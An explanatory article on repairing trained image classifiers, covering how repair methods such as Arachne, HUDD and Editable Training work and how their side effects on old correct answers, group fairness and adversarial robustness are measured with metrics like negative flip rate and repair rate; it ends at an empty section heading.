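# Side effects of repairing neural networks: what fixing errors does to robustness and fairness, and how to measure it

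## What is neural network repair, and what counts as a side effect?

Neural network repair means changing a trained neural network so that it gives correct answers on inputs it used to get wrong. Most published methods come from software engineering, where researchers also call it "model fixing", and most work on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A repair that does what its developer wanted can still have side effects, which are unintended changes to the network. It may make right answers wrong, make the network easier to fool, or widen the gap in errors between groups of people.

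*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen repair methods and included a classifier that sorts photographs of faces into two classes. The classifier was 90.33 percent accurate on a test set of 1,976 photographs, with 1,785 right answers and 191 wrong ones. Suppose (the numbers from here on are invented) that a developer gathers a separate batch of photographs on which the classifier fails, repairs it on that batch, and runs the test set again. The classifier now gets 1,805 photographs right, so its accuracy has risen by one percentage point and the repair looks like a success.

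A repair that gives a face classifier a net gain of 20 correct answers may well be an improvement. But the net gain is the same whether the repair corrects 20 answers and spoils none, or corrects 120 and spoils 100. You also can't tell from the total whose faces the network now gets wrong, or whether a tiny change to a photograph now changes an answer that used to stay the same.

### What a repair changes

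A classifier like this takes an image's pixel values, computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. It computes the scores through layers of simple units called neurons, which multiply their inputs by numbers called weights, add up the results and pass the total on. A training algorithm sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them little by little to reduce the errors on a large set of labelled examples. After training, the weights normally stay fixed.

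We can picture every possible photograph as a point in a space with very many dimensions. The weights divide that space into regions, one or more for each class, and the decision boundary is the surface where two classes tie for the highest score. A small change is enough to move a photograph across the boundary if it is already close. A failing input, which the original model gets wrong, is a point on the wrong side. Most repairs change the weights to move the boundary, in the hope that the failing inputs end up on the right side and all other inputs stay on the side they were on.

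Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), in *NNrepair*, give a toy example in which raising a single last-layer weight from 1.5 to 1.6 corrects the label of the failing input and leaves the labels of the other inputs in the example unchanged. This is the ideal result, but the network is tiny and there are only a handful of inputs to check. In a network of realistic size, nobody can check every input, and Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, point out that changing even one weight can affect the output on all of them. Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, likewise warn that keeping the new weights as close as possible to the old ones does not guarantee a small change in behaviour.

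Definitions of repair differ somewhat in scope. Fu and Li start from a trained network and a set of inputs it gets wrong, and ask for a network that behaves correctly on those inputs, ideally with little or no change on any others. *PRUNE* (2025), a paper on making networks forget chosen training data, allows changes to the architecture as well as the weights, and includes the repair of maliciously attacked networks. You et al. define a fault more narrowly, as a wrong prediction, so they exclude methods aimed directly at unfairness or at backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a model). This definition suits the study of side effects because any change in fairness after such a repair is unintended.

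### Two neighbouring activities

Debugging the code that trains a network is a different task, although the literature often calls it repair too. In *Repairing Deep Neural Networks*, Islam et al. (2020) collected 667 pairs of bugs and fixes from neural network programs. The most common fixes concerned the dimensions of the data and the way the network's parts connect. These fixes change source code, so they affect the model's answers only after a developer retrains it. Islam et al. found that they have side effects too, often introducing new bugs. *Repairing DNN Architecture* (2023) addresses the related question of what a developer should change when a model performs badly after its first training.

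Papers differ on what counts as model repair. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025), which describes a case at the Japanese technology company Fujitsu, lists three types: correcting the training program, retraining on data chosen or generated to suit the failure, and changing the weights directly. You and colleagues exclude the first type. Their definition is more useful for studying what happens to a model that people already rely on.

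Repair also differs from replacement, which means training a new model, perhaps with a better algorithm or a different architecture. You and colleagues distinguish the two because repair tries to find and correct the faulty element of an existing model, be it data, a layer or a neuron. The distinction is less clear in practice, since some repair methods retrain the whole network while others alter only chosen layers or neurons. *Positive-congruent training* (2021), as summarised in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021), showed that two models can differ in a significant number of answers, with the second wrong where the first was right, even when only their random starting weights differ. Some of the new errors that follow a repair by full retraining may therefore come from the retraining itself and have little to do with the failing inputs.

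### The data behind a repair

Repair experiments use four datasets, and interpreting a result requires knowing which one it comes from. In their face experiment, You and colleagues used 17,778 photographs for training, 1,975 for validation, 1,976 for repair and 1,976 for testing. The original model learned its weights from the training set. The repair set provides new examples, including ones the model gets wrong, for repair methods that need them. A method usually produces several candidate models, and the developer uses the validation set to choose among them. The test set isn't used in any of these steps, so it gives the best available estimate of how the repaired model will perform on new photographs.

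A repair may use more than one of these sets. Nakagawa and colleagues gave their method failing images from the repair set. To limit new errors, they also included images from the training set that the model already classified correctly.

Published evaluations have not always kept the sets separate. You et al. criticize some earlier work for using validation data, or even part of the test data, to carry out the repair. Accuracy on those images then partly reflects the method's earlier use of them. Side effects also tend to look smaller than they are when measured on data that the method was designed to protect.

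### Four outcomes for every input

Compare the original and the repaired model on one input and there are only four possibilities. Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues, in *An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks*, set them out in a two-by-two table. Here it is with one set of invented numbers that fits the face classifier above:

| | Wrong after repair | Right after repair |
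|---|---|---|
| Wrong before repair | Non-repaired: 151 | Repaired: 40 |
| Right before repair | Broken: 20 | Non-broken: 1,765 |

The repaired and non-repaired photographs add up to the 191 original errors. The broken ones are new errors. Other papers call broken inputs negative flips or regressions, and repaired inputs positive flips. Accuracy depends only on the sum of the right-hand column, 40 plus 1,765, so a repair that corrected 120 photographs and broke 100 would have the same accuracy as this one.

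The table also shows the difference between a side effect and a failed repair. Users are no worse off than before on the 151 non-repaired photographs, but the repair did harm on the 20 broken ones. A side effect and a failed repair can each occur without the other. For example, GenMuNN is a method that makes small random mutations to weights and keeps the promising ones. On four of the five datasets that You and colleagues tried, it corrected nothing but also broke nothing.

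Which cell an input ends up in is partly predictable. Ishimoto and colleagues applied Arachne, a method that searches for better values for a few suspect weights, to classifiers of clothing, everyday objects and traffic signs. They targeted each classifier's three most frequent mistakes one at a time, producing nine repaired models. Wrong predictions to which the original model had assigned a high probability tended to stay wrong. Correct predictions tended to break when the model had spread its probability over several classes. Both findings fit the picture of a moving boundary, where inputs near the boundary cross it easily, whether that fixes or breaks the prediction. However, the study covered only one method and counted the outcomes on the same test images it had used for the repairs, so the pattern may differ on new images.

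Ishimoto and colleagues use "side effect" only for the broken cell. This definition is too narrow for the face classifier, where two other kinds of damage can be missing from the table. The three properties below cover these as well as the broken cell.

### Backward compatibility

A repaired model is backward compatible to the extent that old correct answers stay correct. The broken cell measures the loss directly.

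New errors can do more harm than old ones because people learn where a system goes wrong and work around it. You et al. give the hypothetical example of a doctor who is used to a diagnostic model. An update introduces mistakes in cases where the model used to be dependable, the doctor trusts it there out of habit, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) reports an experiment with the same structure, though the task was artificial. Workers labelled objects as defective or not with the help of an AI called Marvin, whose recommendations were initially right 80 percent of the time. They could accept a recommendation or take a penalty to get the correct answer without it. The teams performed worse after an update that introduced new kinds of error, even though Marvin's accuracy had gone up, and better after updates that kept to the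 old pattern of errors.

Customers differ in how strictly they want side effects limited. Nakagawa and colleagues at Fujitsu distinguish between requiring that overall accuracy not fall and the much stricter requirement that no correct answer in the targeted class become wrong. In their trial with pictures of partly hidden cars, the repair met the first requirement but not the second.

### Group fairness

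Group fairness means that a model treats demographic groups alike, for instance by making errors at similar rates for each. Individual fairness means that similar people get similar results. Checking group fairness requires choosing a sensitive attribute, such as race, gender or age, and comparing the groups it defines. One of the set-ups in *A Large-scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Deep Learning Models* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used race as the sensitive attribute for a classifier that predicted gender from face photographs. The photographs came from UTKFace, the collection that You and colleagues also use.

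If 36 of the 40 repaired photographs show people from one group and the other 4 show people from a second group, while 18 of the 20 broken ones show people from the second group and the other 2 show people from the first, then the first group has a net gain of 34 right answers and the second has a net loss of 14. The repair has improved the service for some people at the expense of others, but this can't be seen from the four totals in the table or the rise in accuracy, which are the same as before.

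Face matching, a related task in which software tries to identify the person in a picture, shows how much harm a wrong answer can do. Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, says a false match led to his arrest and the loss of his job, his home and custody of two children (Oladeji, 2026, *North Carolina man says AI misidentification led to wrongful arrest*). CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. Individual cases are not evidence of a gap between groups, but they show the harm a repair could do by creating one. If a repair reduced false matches overall but increased them for one group, members of that group would face more such arrests than before.

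### Adversarial robustness

Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps giving correct answers when someone makes small changes to its inputs to cause errors. For example, an attacker might take a photograph that the model classifies correctly and search for a change to the pixels, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes the model misclassify it. Someone could also tamper with a road sign so that a self-driving car's software misreads it but a human driver would not.

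Robustness can fall even when every cell of the table stays the same. A repair may move the decision boundary closer to photographs that the model still classifies correctly. These photographs count as non-broken, but an attacker can now cause an error with a smaller change to them. Detecting this requires attacking both the original and the repaired model and comparing the results.

"Robustness" can also mean resistance to natural corruptions such as fog, rain or a blurred lens, which causes some confusion. Qi, Wang and colleagues use it in this sense in *ArchRepair* when they write about corruptions that networks meet in the real world. Fog degrades a picture regardless of where the boundary lies, whereas an attacker looks for the nearest place to cross it. A repair that trains a network on foggy street scenes could therefore raise its accuracy in fog while bringing the boundary closer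 in some direction that only an attacker would try, so each kind of robustness needs its own test. The study by You and colleagues mentions both fog and attacks when defining robustness, but measures only attacks. It recommends the best-scoring methods for systems that must withstand "noise and adversarial examples", but its experiments support that advice only for adversarial examples.

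## How do repair methods work, and why can they do harm elsewhere?

Designing a repair method means deciding which parts of the network may change and how to choose their new values. You et al. sort methods into three levels by which parts may change. Model-level methods retrain the whole network or fine-tune it (continue training for a while from the current weights), usually on extra or altered data. Layer-level methods change one or a few chosen layers. Neuron-level methods change the weights of a few chosen neurons, sometimes only about ten weights in all. A developer who thinks the failures come from gaps in the training data would pick a model-level method, and one who thinks particular neurons learned badly would pick a neuron-level one.

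Repair methods search for new values that make a quantity, called the objective, as large or as small as possible. In ordinary training the objective is the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the right label a low probability. Some repairs keep this objective and change the data, while others add terms to it or replace it. A property that is not in the objective may well survive the repair, but the procedure does nothing to preserve it.

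### Model level: new data or a new loss

The most obvious way to fix a failure is to train on more examples like it, but finding and labelling them takes a lot of work. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) presents HUDD, a method for reducing this work. The researchers worked with IEE, a company that makes sensors for cars. One of IEE's networks sorts pictures of a driver's eye into eight gaze directions.

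HUDD starts from the images the network gets wrong. For each one, it traces the winning score back through the layers to calculate how much each neuron contributed, which produces a heatmap of the neurons that mattered most. It then groups failures with similar heatmaps, on the assumption that they have a common cause. In the gaze network, one cluster contained images of eyes with barely visible pupils, and another contained images of gazes close to the dividing line between two directions. A third contained images of eyes looking straight ahead, for which the network had no class. More training can't repair that last kind of failure, so an engineer would have to add a class.

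To repair the failures that training can fix, the engineer gathers a large batch of new, unlabeled pictures. HUDD assigns each picture to the cluster with the most similar failure and keeps only a limited number per cluster. With 10,000 test pictures and an accuracy of 90 percent, it would keep 300 of the new pictures under the setting that Fahmy and colleagues used, and a cluster with a tenth of the failures would receive 30 of them. The engineer labels the pictures that HUDD keeps. HUDD then duplicates pictures from the smaller clusters until all clusters are the same size, adds all of these pictures to the original training set and retrains the network from its current weights.

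This last step minimizes the ordinary loss on both the old training pictures and the new ones. The duplication gives rare kinds of failure as much weight as common ones. Fahmy and colleagues keep the original training set so that accuracy doesn't fall where the network had no errors. This protects the old answers only in aggregate, because losing one right answer while gaining another can leave the loss unchanged.

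*Apricot* (Zhang and Chan, 2019) repairs a network using a set of submodels, which have the same architecture but are each trained on only part of the training data. Suppose the original network misclassifies an image that 12 of 20 submodels classify correctly. Apricot averages the weights of those 12 and, separately, the weights of the 8 that get it wrong. It moves each weight of the original towards the first average, away from the second, or both. It then trains the adjusted network on the full training set and repeats the process on the result.

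The weight adjustment makes the network more like the submodels that are right about the failing picture, regardless of what those submodels get wrong elsewhere. The training that follows can undo some of the damage, but it again minimizes the loss on the training set, which doesn't directly measure robustness to attacks or differences between groups.

With Editable Training, most of the work comes before there is any failure to repair. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, train a network so that later corrections will be quick and will disturb little else. The correction itself is simple: take small steps that raise the probability of the desired label until that label wins. During training, the computer repeatedly rehearses such corrections. It picks an image and a random label, makes the correction in up to ten steps, and works out how the original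 weights should have differed for the correction to go better. The objective has three parts:

total loss = ordinary loss + c₁ × edit loss + c₂ × locality loss

The edit loss is positive when the correction has not succeeded within the allowed steps. The locality loss measures how much the correction changes the network's probabilities on other inputs, averaged over those inputs. The constants c₁ and c₂ weight the two extra terms.

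Among the model-level methods here, only Editable Training directly rewards leaving the old behaviour alone. The locality loss has limits, however. It averages over ordinary inputs, so attacked ones don't enter into it, and a small shift for everybody can cost as much as a large shift for a small group. It also preserves old mistakes as faithfully as old right answers. (The classification is a little arbitrary, too. You and colleagues count the method as model-level because it involves retraining, but Sinitsin and colleagues often let the correction itself touch only one block of layers.)

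DeepRepair and FSGMix are for developers who have only a few failures and want the network to handle many similar ones. *DeepRepair* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2020) deals with pictures spoiled by fog, blur or noise. It uses style transfer, which repaints one picture in the look of another, so that a clear training picture of a dog takes on the haze of a failing picture but keeps its label. The method sorts the failures into five clusters and favors typical members as sources for the style. It also mixes in ordinary alterations such as rotation, partly to avoid fitting the network too closely to one kind of haze.

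DeepRepair's objective is the ordinary loss on the clear picture plus a penalty if the network's predictions differ between that picture and two altered versions of it. It therefore rewards accuracy on clear pictures and consistent predictions under alterations that resemble the failures. Yu and colleagues leave alterations chosen by an attacker to future work. FSGMix, described by You and colleagues, uses a handful of failures to estimate how to set the alterations, makes two altered copies of every training picture and fine-tunes the network on the enlarged set. It also rewards correct labels on pictures that resemble the training data or the known failures.

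### Layer level: the smallest change that works

Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, repair networks without retraining. They define repair as finding the smallest change δ to the network's weights θ such that the network with weights θ + δ correctly labels every input in a set S of failing inputs. One way to measure the size of δ is to add up the absolute changes in all the weights. In their worked example, they also require the correct class to win by a margin of 0.1, which rules out ties.

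Earlier tools could find the smallest change that corrects an error when only a single layer was changed. 3M-DNN extends the search to several layers by splitting the network into two or more parts at chosen layers. With two parts, it first picks new values for the neurons at the split. It then searches for the smallest change to the first part that produces those values, and the smallest change to the second part that turns them into the correct label. Both searches use a verifier, a program that can prove statements about a network's outputs. 3M-DNN adds the sizes of the two changes and repeats the process with other values until it reaches its time limit, keeping the smallest total it finds.

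The objective is to correct the inputs in S while changing the weights as little as possible. Refaeli and Katz want a small change because they expect it to preserve the network's behaviour on other inputs, but the problem doesn't include any other inputs. This protection can be weak, as in their example of a toy network that takes a single number and gives the wrong label for the input 1. The best repair to one layer has size 2.21 and the repair to two layers has size 2.11. They prefer the two-layer repair for its smaller impact on behaviour. But the network has no constant terms, so for positive inputs both of its output scores grow in proportion to the input. Either repair therefore flips the label of every positive input.

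Verification is also slow, so You et al. limited 3M-DNN to repairing one part of each network. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the multi-layer version. The other layer-level method in their study, REASSURE, adds a patch intended to change the network's behavior only near the failing inputs.

### Neuron level: a few suspect weights

*Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) adapts a strategy from the automatic repair of ordinary programs, where a tool finds suspicious lines and then tries changes to them. Arachne first looks for suspicious weights. It computes two quantities for every weight, using the failing inputs and an equal number of randomly chosen inputs that the network gets right.

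The gradient loss measures how fast the loss changes as the weight changes, so a high value suggests that the weight is partly causing the errors. The forward impact measures how much the weight contributes to the output. For a weight that connects neuron i to neuron j, Arachne multiplies the weight by neuron i's average output, then divides the result by the sum of these products over all of neuron j's incoming weights. It multiplies this share by the rate at which the network's final output changes with neuron j's output. If the weight's product is 0.6 and the products sum to 1.5, its share is 0.4. If the final output rises by 0.5 for each unit increase in neuron j's output, the forward impact is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

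Arachne computes both quantities for each weight twice, once on the failing inputs and once on the correct ones, and divides the first result by one plus the second. This gives each weight two scores, which are high when the weight matters for the failures and matters little for the right answers. Arachne keeps every weight that no other weight beats on both scores. In experiments with pictures of clothing, everyday objects and traffic signs, this left about 8 to 14 weights per network on average.

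The second phase uses differential evolution, a method loosely modelled on natural selection, to search for new values for these weights. Arachne starts with 100 candidates, each a list of new values drawn at random from the typical range for the layer. To challenge a candidate, it picks three others, subtracts the third from the second, and adds a multiple of the result to the first. The challenger takes most of its values from this mixture and replaces the candidate if its fitness is at least as high. The search ends after 100 rounds, or sooner if the best candidate stops improving.

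Fitness is the objective here, and its definition explains a good deal about Arachne's side effects. An input that the changed network classifies correctly scores 1. One that it gets wrong scores 1/(loss + 1), which is below 1 and falls as the error gets worse. Then

fitness = (sum of scores on inputs that were right) + α × (sum of scores on inputs that were wrong)

where α is a constant, 10 by default. Take a failing input with a loss of 1, which scores one half. Correcting it adds 10 × ½ = 5 to the fitness. If an input that used to be right becomes wrong with a loss of 1, the fitness drops by ½. At these losses, one repaired input is worth ten broken ones.

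A correct answer also scores exactly 1, however close the input is to the decision boundary. Sohn and colleagues chose this deliberately, so that the search could not gain fitness by making right answers more certain while leaving the wrong ones unfixed. But it also means that a repair could move every correctly classified input much closer to the boundary without losing any fitness.

I-REPAIR, a later method, also uses gradients to find the weights that influence failing inputs more than correct ones. It then adjusts those weights by ordinary training steps, which suits a developer who no longer has the training set. According to You and colleagues, this choice of weights protects the correct answers. INNER looks for neurons that contribute to wrong answers and trains their weights so that failing inputs produce internal features like those of inputs the network handles well. This objective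 does not directly reward resisting attacks or treating groups equally, though You and colleagues commend INNER's designers for measuring most of these properties afterwards.

### A repair with two weights

A classifier with only two weights shows how correcting one error can cause others. Each input x is a pair of numbers, and the weights are w = (1, 0). The score w·x is the first weight times the first number plus the second weight times the second number, and the classifier labels x "positive" when the score is above zero. Assume every input really is positive, so any score of zero or less is an error.

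The input F = (−0.5, 2) has a score of −0.5 and fails. A developer wants the smallest change to the weights that gives F a score of 0.1, an increase of 0.6. If we measure the size of a change by its ordinary straight-line length, the smallest one points in the direction of F itself:

δ = 0.6 / (F·F) × F = 0.6 / 4.25 × (−0.5, 2) ≈ (−0.071, 0.282)

The new weights are w′ ≈ (0.929, 0.282). The table shows the effect on F and on two inputs that the classifier already got right, P = (0.6, −1.5) and Q = (0.4, −2). The distance from an input to the boundary is its score divided by the length of the weight vector. That length is 1 before the repair and about 0.97 after it.

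| Input | Score before | Score after | Distance to boundary before | Distance to boundary after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | −0.50 | 0.10 | on the wrong side | 0.10 |
| P | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Q | 0.40 | −0.19 | 0.40 | on the wrong side |

Q is a negative flip. P is still right, but an attacker who can shift an input by 0.2 can now easily move P to the boundary, which wasn't possible before the repair. Accuracy on the three inputs is two out of three both before and after the repair.

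This is the problem that Refaeli and Katz pose, with one failing input and a different measure of size. Their measure, the sum of the absolute changes, doesn't help, because the smallest repair under it raises the second weight by 0.3 and leaves the first alone. Q is then wrong again, and P is again 0.14 from the boundary.

### Weights that many inputs share

Repairing F changes the score of every input x by δ·x, which is about 0.14 times F·x. Inputs at right angles to F, such as (2, 0.5), keep their scores. P and Q point almost the opposite way from F, so their scores fall. The input (−0.2, 1) points roughly the same way as F, so its score rises, and the repair corrects it although the developer never considered it. The same change that does the damage also corrects inputs outside the repair set, so a developer can't simply remove the damage and keep the corrections.

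Inputs share weights in real networks too, and Sinitsin and colleagues tested the consequences. They took a network that sorted small pictures into ten classes with an error rate of 6.3 percent, and made 1,000 separate edits, each making the network assign a randomly chosen label to one test picture. With plain training steps, a single edit changed the error rate on the whole test set by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The best of the other step rules, applied to only one block of layers, reduced this to 1.8 points. With plain steps, the change was 18.3 points when they edited only the first block of layers and 4.8 points when they edited only the last. This may be because early weights affect every later layer, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

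The damage fell mostly on pictures from the same class as the edited one. As in the two-weight example, changing the output for one picture shifts the outputs for similar pictures in the same direction. This shift does harm when the forced label is wrong, as most random labels are. In a real repair, where the forced label is correct, the shift would help similar pictures that share that label and hurt those that don't.

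The random labels made the edits in this experiment harsher than normal repairs. But Sinitsin and colleagues also edited a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, to give 1,000 hard photographs their true labels. A single edit still changed the error rate by 4.5 percentage points on average. Shared weights, which spread the effects of a correction, are therefore a tested cause of broken answers, at least for edits to one picture at a time.

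The side effects of a repair also depend on which weights the method changes. Sohn and colleagues compared Arachne's full method of selecting weights with a version that used only the gradient loss. On images of everyday objects, the full version broke 3.1 percent of the correct answers and the gradient-only version broke 5.9 percent. (The paper's text gives 0.31 percent for the full version, but only 3.1 fits the other counts.) The gradient-only version fixed somewhat more errors, but it left the network with about 103 fewer correct answers than before the repair, compared with 14 fewer for the full version. On images of clothing and traffic signs, the two versions broke nearly equal shares of the correct answers.

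They conjecture that the gap arises because a weight with little forward impact needs a large change before it alters any label, and that this large change then disturbs the outputs for other inputs. For neuron-level repair in general, You et al. suggest that changing neurons one by one may upset the way they work together. This is plausible, but You et al. did not test it separately.

### Overfitting to a few failures

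In the two-weight example, F alone determined the direction of the change. With ten failures scattered in different directions, the smallest change would have had to fix all ten, and it might have been closer to one that works for the whole population of inputs. A repair overfits when it relies on peculiarities of the given failures that others don't share.

Overfitting could show up in two ways, and the evidence for them differs. First, the repair may not correct new failures of the same kind, which makes it less successful but is not a side effect. Sohn and colleagues found that, for the most common mistake on everyday objects, Arachne's repairs corrected 83 percent of the failures used to make them and 71 percent of new ones. Results were more erratic for traffic signs, which had fewer than twenty failures of each type to learn from, and the researchers suspect that the small numbers were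 the cause.

The other possibility is that fitting a few failures closely breaks answers that were right or weakens robustness. This is the possibility that matters for side effects, but the sources mostly support it with plausible arguments rather than tests. Yu and colleagues say that fine-tuning on a small set of failures alone would obviously overfit and do badly on ordinary test pictures. They use this claim to motivate DeepRepair and don't test it separately. You and colleagues suggest that "robust overfitting" to a limited number of failing examples may be why HUDD lowers robustness in their experiments. This explanation doesn't fit HUDD well, because the term normally describes networks trained on attacked inputs, which HUDD doesn't use.

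One could test the claim directly by running the same repair with 10, 100 and 1,000 failures, holding everything else fixed, and counting the broken answers and successful attacks each time. Comparing old and new failures can't replace this test, because that comparison includes no inputs that the network handled correctly before the repair.

### What the objectives leave out

The solution ignored P and Q because the developer's problem did not include them. Adding them would not have solved the problem in this case, because F + ⅓P + ¾Q = (0, 0). For any choice of the two weights, the score of F plus a third of the score of P plus three quarters of the score of Q is therefore zero, so the three scores can't all be positive. A classifier of this form has to get at least one of the three inputs wrong, and the developer can only choose which.

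Large networks usually have far more room to change one output without disturbing others. Sinitsin and colleagues found that weak versions of their two extra terms made edits less disruptive and left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, which they attribute to networks having more weights than the task needs. With the same type of edit, the average shift in the error rate fell from 1.8 to 0.9 percentage points. When they made the locality term ten times stronger, the shift fell to 0.7 points, but the network's error rate before any edit rose from 6.3 to 7.2 percent. Part of the damage in ordinary networks is therefore avoidable, and comes from training and repairing them with objectives that don't penalize it.

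The constant α in Arachne provides a second test, because it controls how the repair weighs broken answers against corrected ones. Sohn and colleagues used different values of α to repair the most frequent mistake on pictures of everyday objects. At α = 10, accuracy rose by 40 percentage points in the class that the failing pictures belonged to and fell by 37 points in the class that the network had mistaken them for. At α = 1, the repair corrected 5.7 percent of the first class and broke 3.8 percent of the second. The direction was the same for clothing and traffic signs. These experiments are evidence that a repair method's objective affects how many correct answers it breaks.

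The case is weaker for robustness and fairness. Arachne's fitness stays the same when P moves from 0.60 to 0.14 from the boundary, and 3M-DNN's problem contains no groups, but leaving a property out of the objective doesn't necessarily make it worse. The repair that moved P closer to the boundary also moved the input (1, 2) further away, from a distance of 1.0 to about 1.5. And if F came from one group of people and P and Q from another, the first group would go from no right answers to all right and the second from all right to half, so the gap between them would shrink from 100 percentage points to 50. If the groups had started level, the same kind of repair would have opened a gap. When an objective omits a property, the direction of change depends on the data, particularly on where the failures come from. Sohn and colleagues used this when they applied Arachne, which has no term for fairness,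 to reduce a gender classifier's errors on pictures of women.

The omission alone therefore doesn't explain why a method tends to lower robustness or widen a gap. You et al. suggest, for example, that 3M-DNN made a face classifier less fair because it concentrates on particular failing inputs, which mostly come from certain categories. That would fit the two-weight example. But their experiment compared whole methods, which differ in their data, their objectives and the number of weights they change, so it can't isolate one cause. They qualify many of their explanations with "likely" or "possibly", and they call for research into how side effects arise during a repair.

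## Which measurements reveal side effects?

Take an invented test in which a developer runs 1,000 inputs through a classifier before and after a repair. The original classifier gets 900 of them right. The repair corrects 30 of the 100 errors and breaks 15 of the 900 right answers. The inputs come from two groups of people, and most of the damage falls on the smaller one:

| | Inputs | Right before | Corrected | Broken | Right after |
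|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 728 | 28 | 5 | 751 |
| Group B | 200 | 172 | 2 | 10 | 164 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 30 | 15 | 915 |

The developer also attacks both versions of the classifier on every input. An input withstands the attack if the classifier labels it correctly and the attack finds no small change that makes the classifier wrong. The number of such inputs falls from 400 to 380, because 45 stop withstanding the attack and 25 others start to.

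### Accuracy, repair rate and negative flip rate

Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of inputs, so it rises here from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. The negative flip rate (NFR) is the share of all inputs that the repair breaks, and the positive flip rate is the share that it corrects:

NFR = broken inputs / all inputs = 15 / 1,000 = 1.5 percent

positive flip rate = corrected inputs / all inputs = 30 / 1,000 = 3.0 percent

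These two rates fix the change in accuracy exactly. Let N be the number of inputs, S the number that stay right, R the number that the repair corrects and B the number that it breaks. The original model gets S + B inputs right and the repaired model gets S + R right. Subtracting one from the other removes S:

change in accuracy = (S + R)/N − (S + B)/N = R/N − B/N = positive flip rate − NFR

In the example, 3.0 − 1.5 gives the rise of 1.5 percentage points.

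The identity also means that two equally accurate models have as many flips in one direction as in the other. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained the same ImageNet classifier twice from different random starting weights. Both were 78.3 percent accurate, but they differed on 10.4 percent of the test pictures. Replacing one with the other would therefore give an NFR of about 5.2 percent with no change in accuracy.

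The repair rate (RR) is the share of failing inputs that the repair corrects:

RR = corrected inputs / failing inputs = 30 / 100 = 30 percent

Multiplying RR by the original error rate gives the positive flip rate, so we can also write the identity as:

change in accuracy = RR × original error rate − NFR

If a model's original error rate is 10 percent, a repair with an RR of 30 percent fixes 30 of every 1,000 inputs, so it can break up to 30 others before accuracy falls. That limit drops to 6 if the original error rate is 2 percent. The more accurate the model already is, the fewer negative flips a repair with the same RR can cause without lowering accuracy.

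NFR is hard to interpret without RR because, as Yan and colleagues point out, a copy of the old model has an NFR of zero, even though it fixes no errors.

It can also help to measure what share of the repaired model's errors are new. Amazon Science's *Preventing updated NLP models from backsliding on particular tasks* introduces negative flip impact, the ratio of negative flips to total prediction errors. The repaired classifier makes 85 errors, including 15 new ones that users have had no chance to learn about, so its negative flip impact is 17.6 percent.

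NFR tends to be higher where error rates are higher, so Yan and colleagues also calculate a relative NFR, which divides the number of negative flips by the number we would expect if the two models' errors were unrelated. The repaired classifier has an error rate of 8.5 percent, so we would expect it to get 76.5 of the 900 originally right inputs wrong. It gets 15 wrong, so its relative NFR is 15 / 76.5, or 19.6 percent. When Yan and colleagues trained a small ImageNet network twice from scratch, the relative NFR was 30.5 percent. A repair that scored around 30 percent on similar data would disturb the old answers about as much as training a new network would.

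The choice of metric can change which method looks better. Sohn and colleagues compared Arachne with ordinary retraining on a common mistake that a network made on pictures of everyday objects. Retraining corrected 75 percent of the targeted failures on average, and Arachne corrected 44 percent. Retraining also left the network with higher overall accuracy. But the researchers called a run successful only if it corrected at least one failure and caused no errors on 200 sampled inputs that the network had got right. By that standard, Arachne succeeded in 80 percent of its runs and retraining in 20 percent.

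### Printed formulas and reported numbers

Reported results don't always match the formulas printed with them. You et al. print a formula for RR that divides by the number of all test inputs. This gives the positive flip rate, which would be 3 percent in the example, not 30, and can never exceed the original error rate. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their original classifier fails on only 2.1 percent of the test images, but they report an RR of 73.97 percent for Apricot, so they can't have used the printed formula to compute it.

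You and colleagues must have calculated RR as a share of the failing inputs, and their results support this. Apricot raised accuracy on MNIST by about 1.16 points and broke 0.39 percent of all inputs (its NFR), so it corrected about 1.55 percent of all inputs. That is 73.8 percent of the inputs that failed, which matches the reported RR up to rounding. On the face photographs, INNER had an RR of 12.73 percent and an NFR of 1.43 percent. If RR is a share of the 9.67 percent of photographs that failed, accuracy should have fallen by 0.20 points, close to the reported fall of 0.17. If RR were a share of all photographs, accuracy would have risen by 11.3 points, to more than 100 percent.

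The same check exposes a probable misprint in the results for the method HybridRepair on CIFAR10S, a collection of small pictures of everyday objects, some in colour and some in grey, that researchers use to study fairness. You and colleagues report an RR of 6.78 percent, an NFR of 34.27 percent and a fall in accuracy from 65.54 to 65.10 percent. That RR means HybridRepair corrected about 2.3 percent of all inputs, so it would have had to break about 2.8 percent to lose 0.44 points of accuracy. An NFR of 34.27 percent would have cut accuracy to about 34 percent.

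Papers that use the same denominator may still count different inputs. Sohn and colleagues define RR on the failing inputs that Arachne used for the repair, while You and colleagues define it on failing test inputs withheld from every method. RR will usually be higher on the inputs used for the repair.

Papers also use different denominators for broken answers. Sohn et al. report a "break rate", which divides by the number of inputs the model classified correctly before the repair. In the example, this is 15 / 900, or 1.67 percent. The general definition of backward compatibility in You et al. also refers to those inputs, but their formula for NFR divides by all inputs. The difference is small for an accurate classifier. For one that is 65 percent accurate, the break rate is about one and a half times the NFR.

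### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

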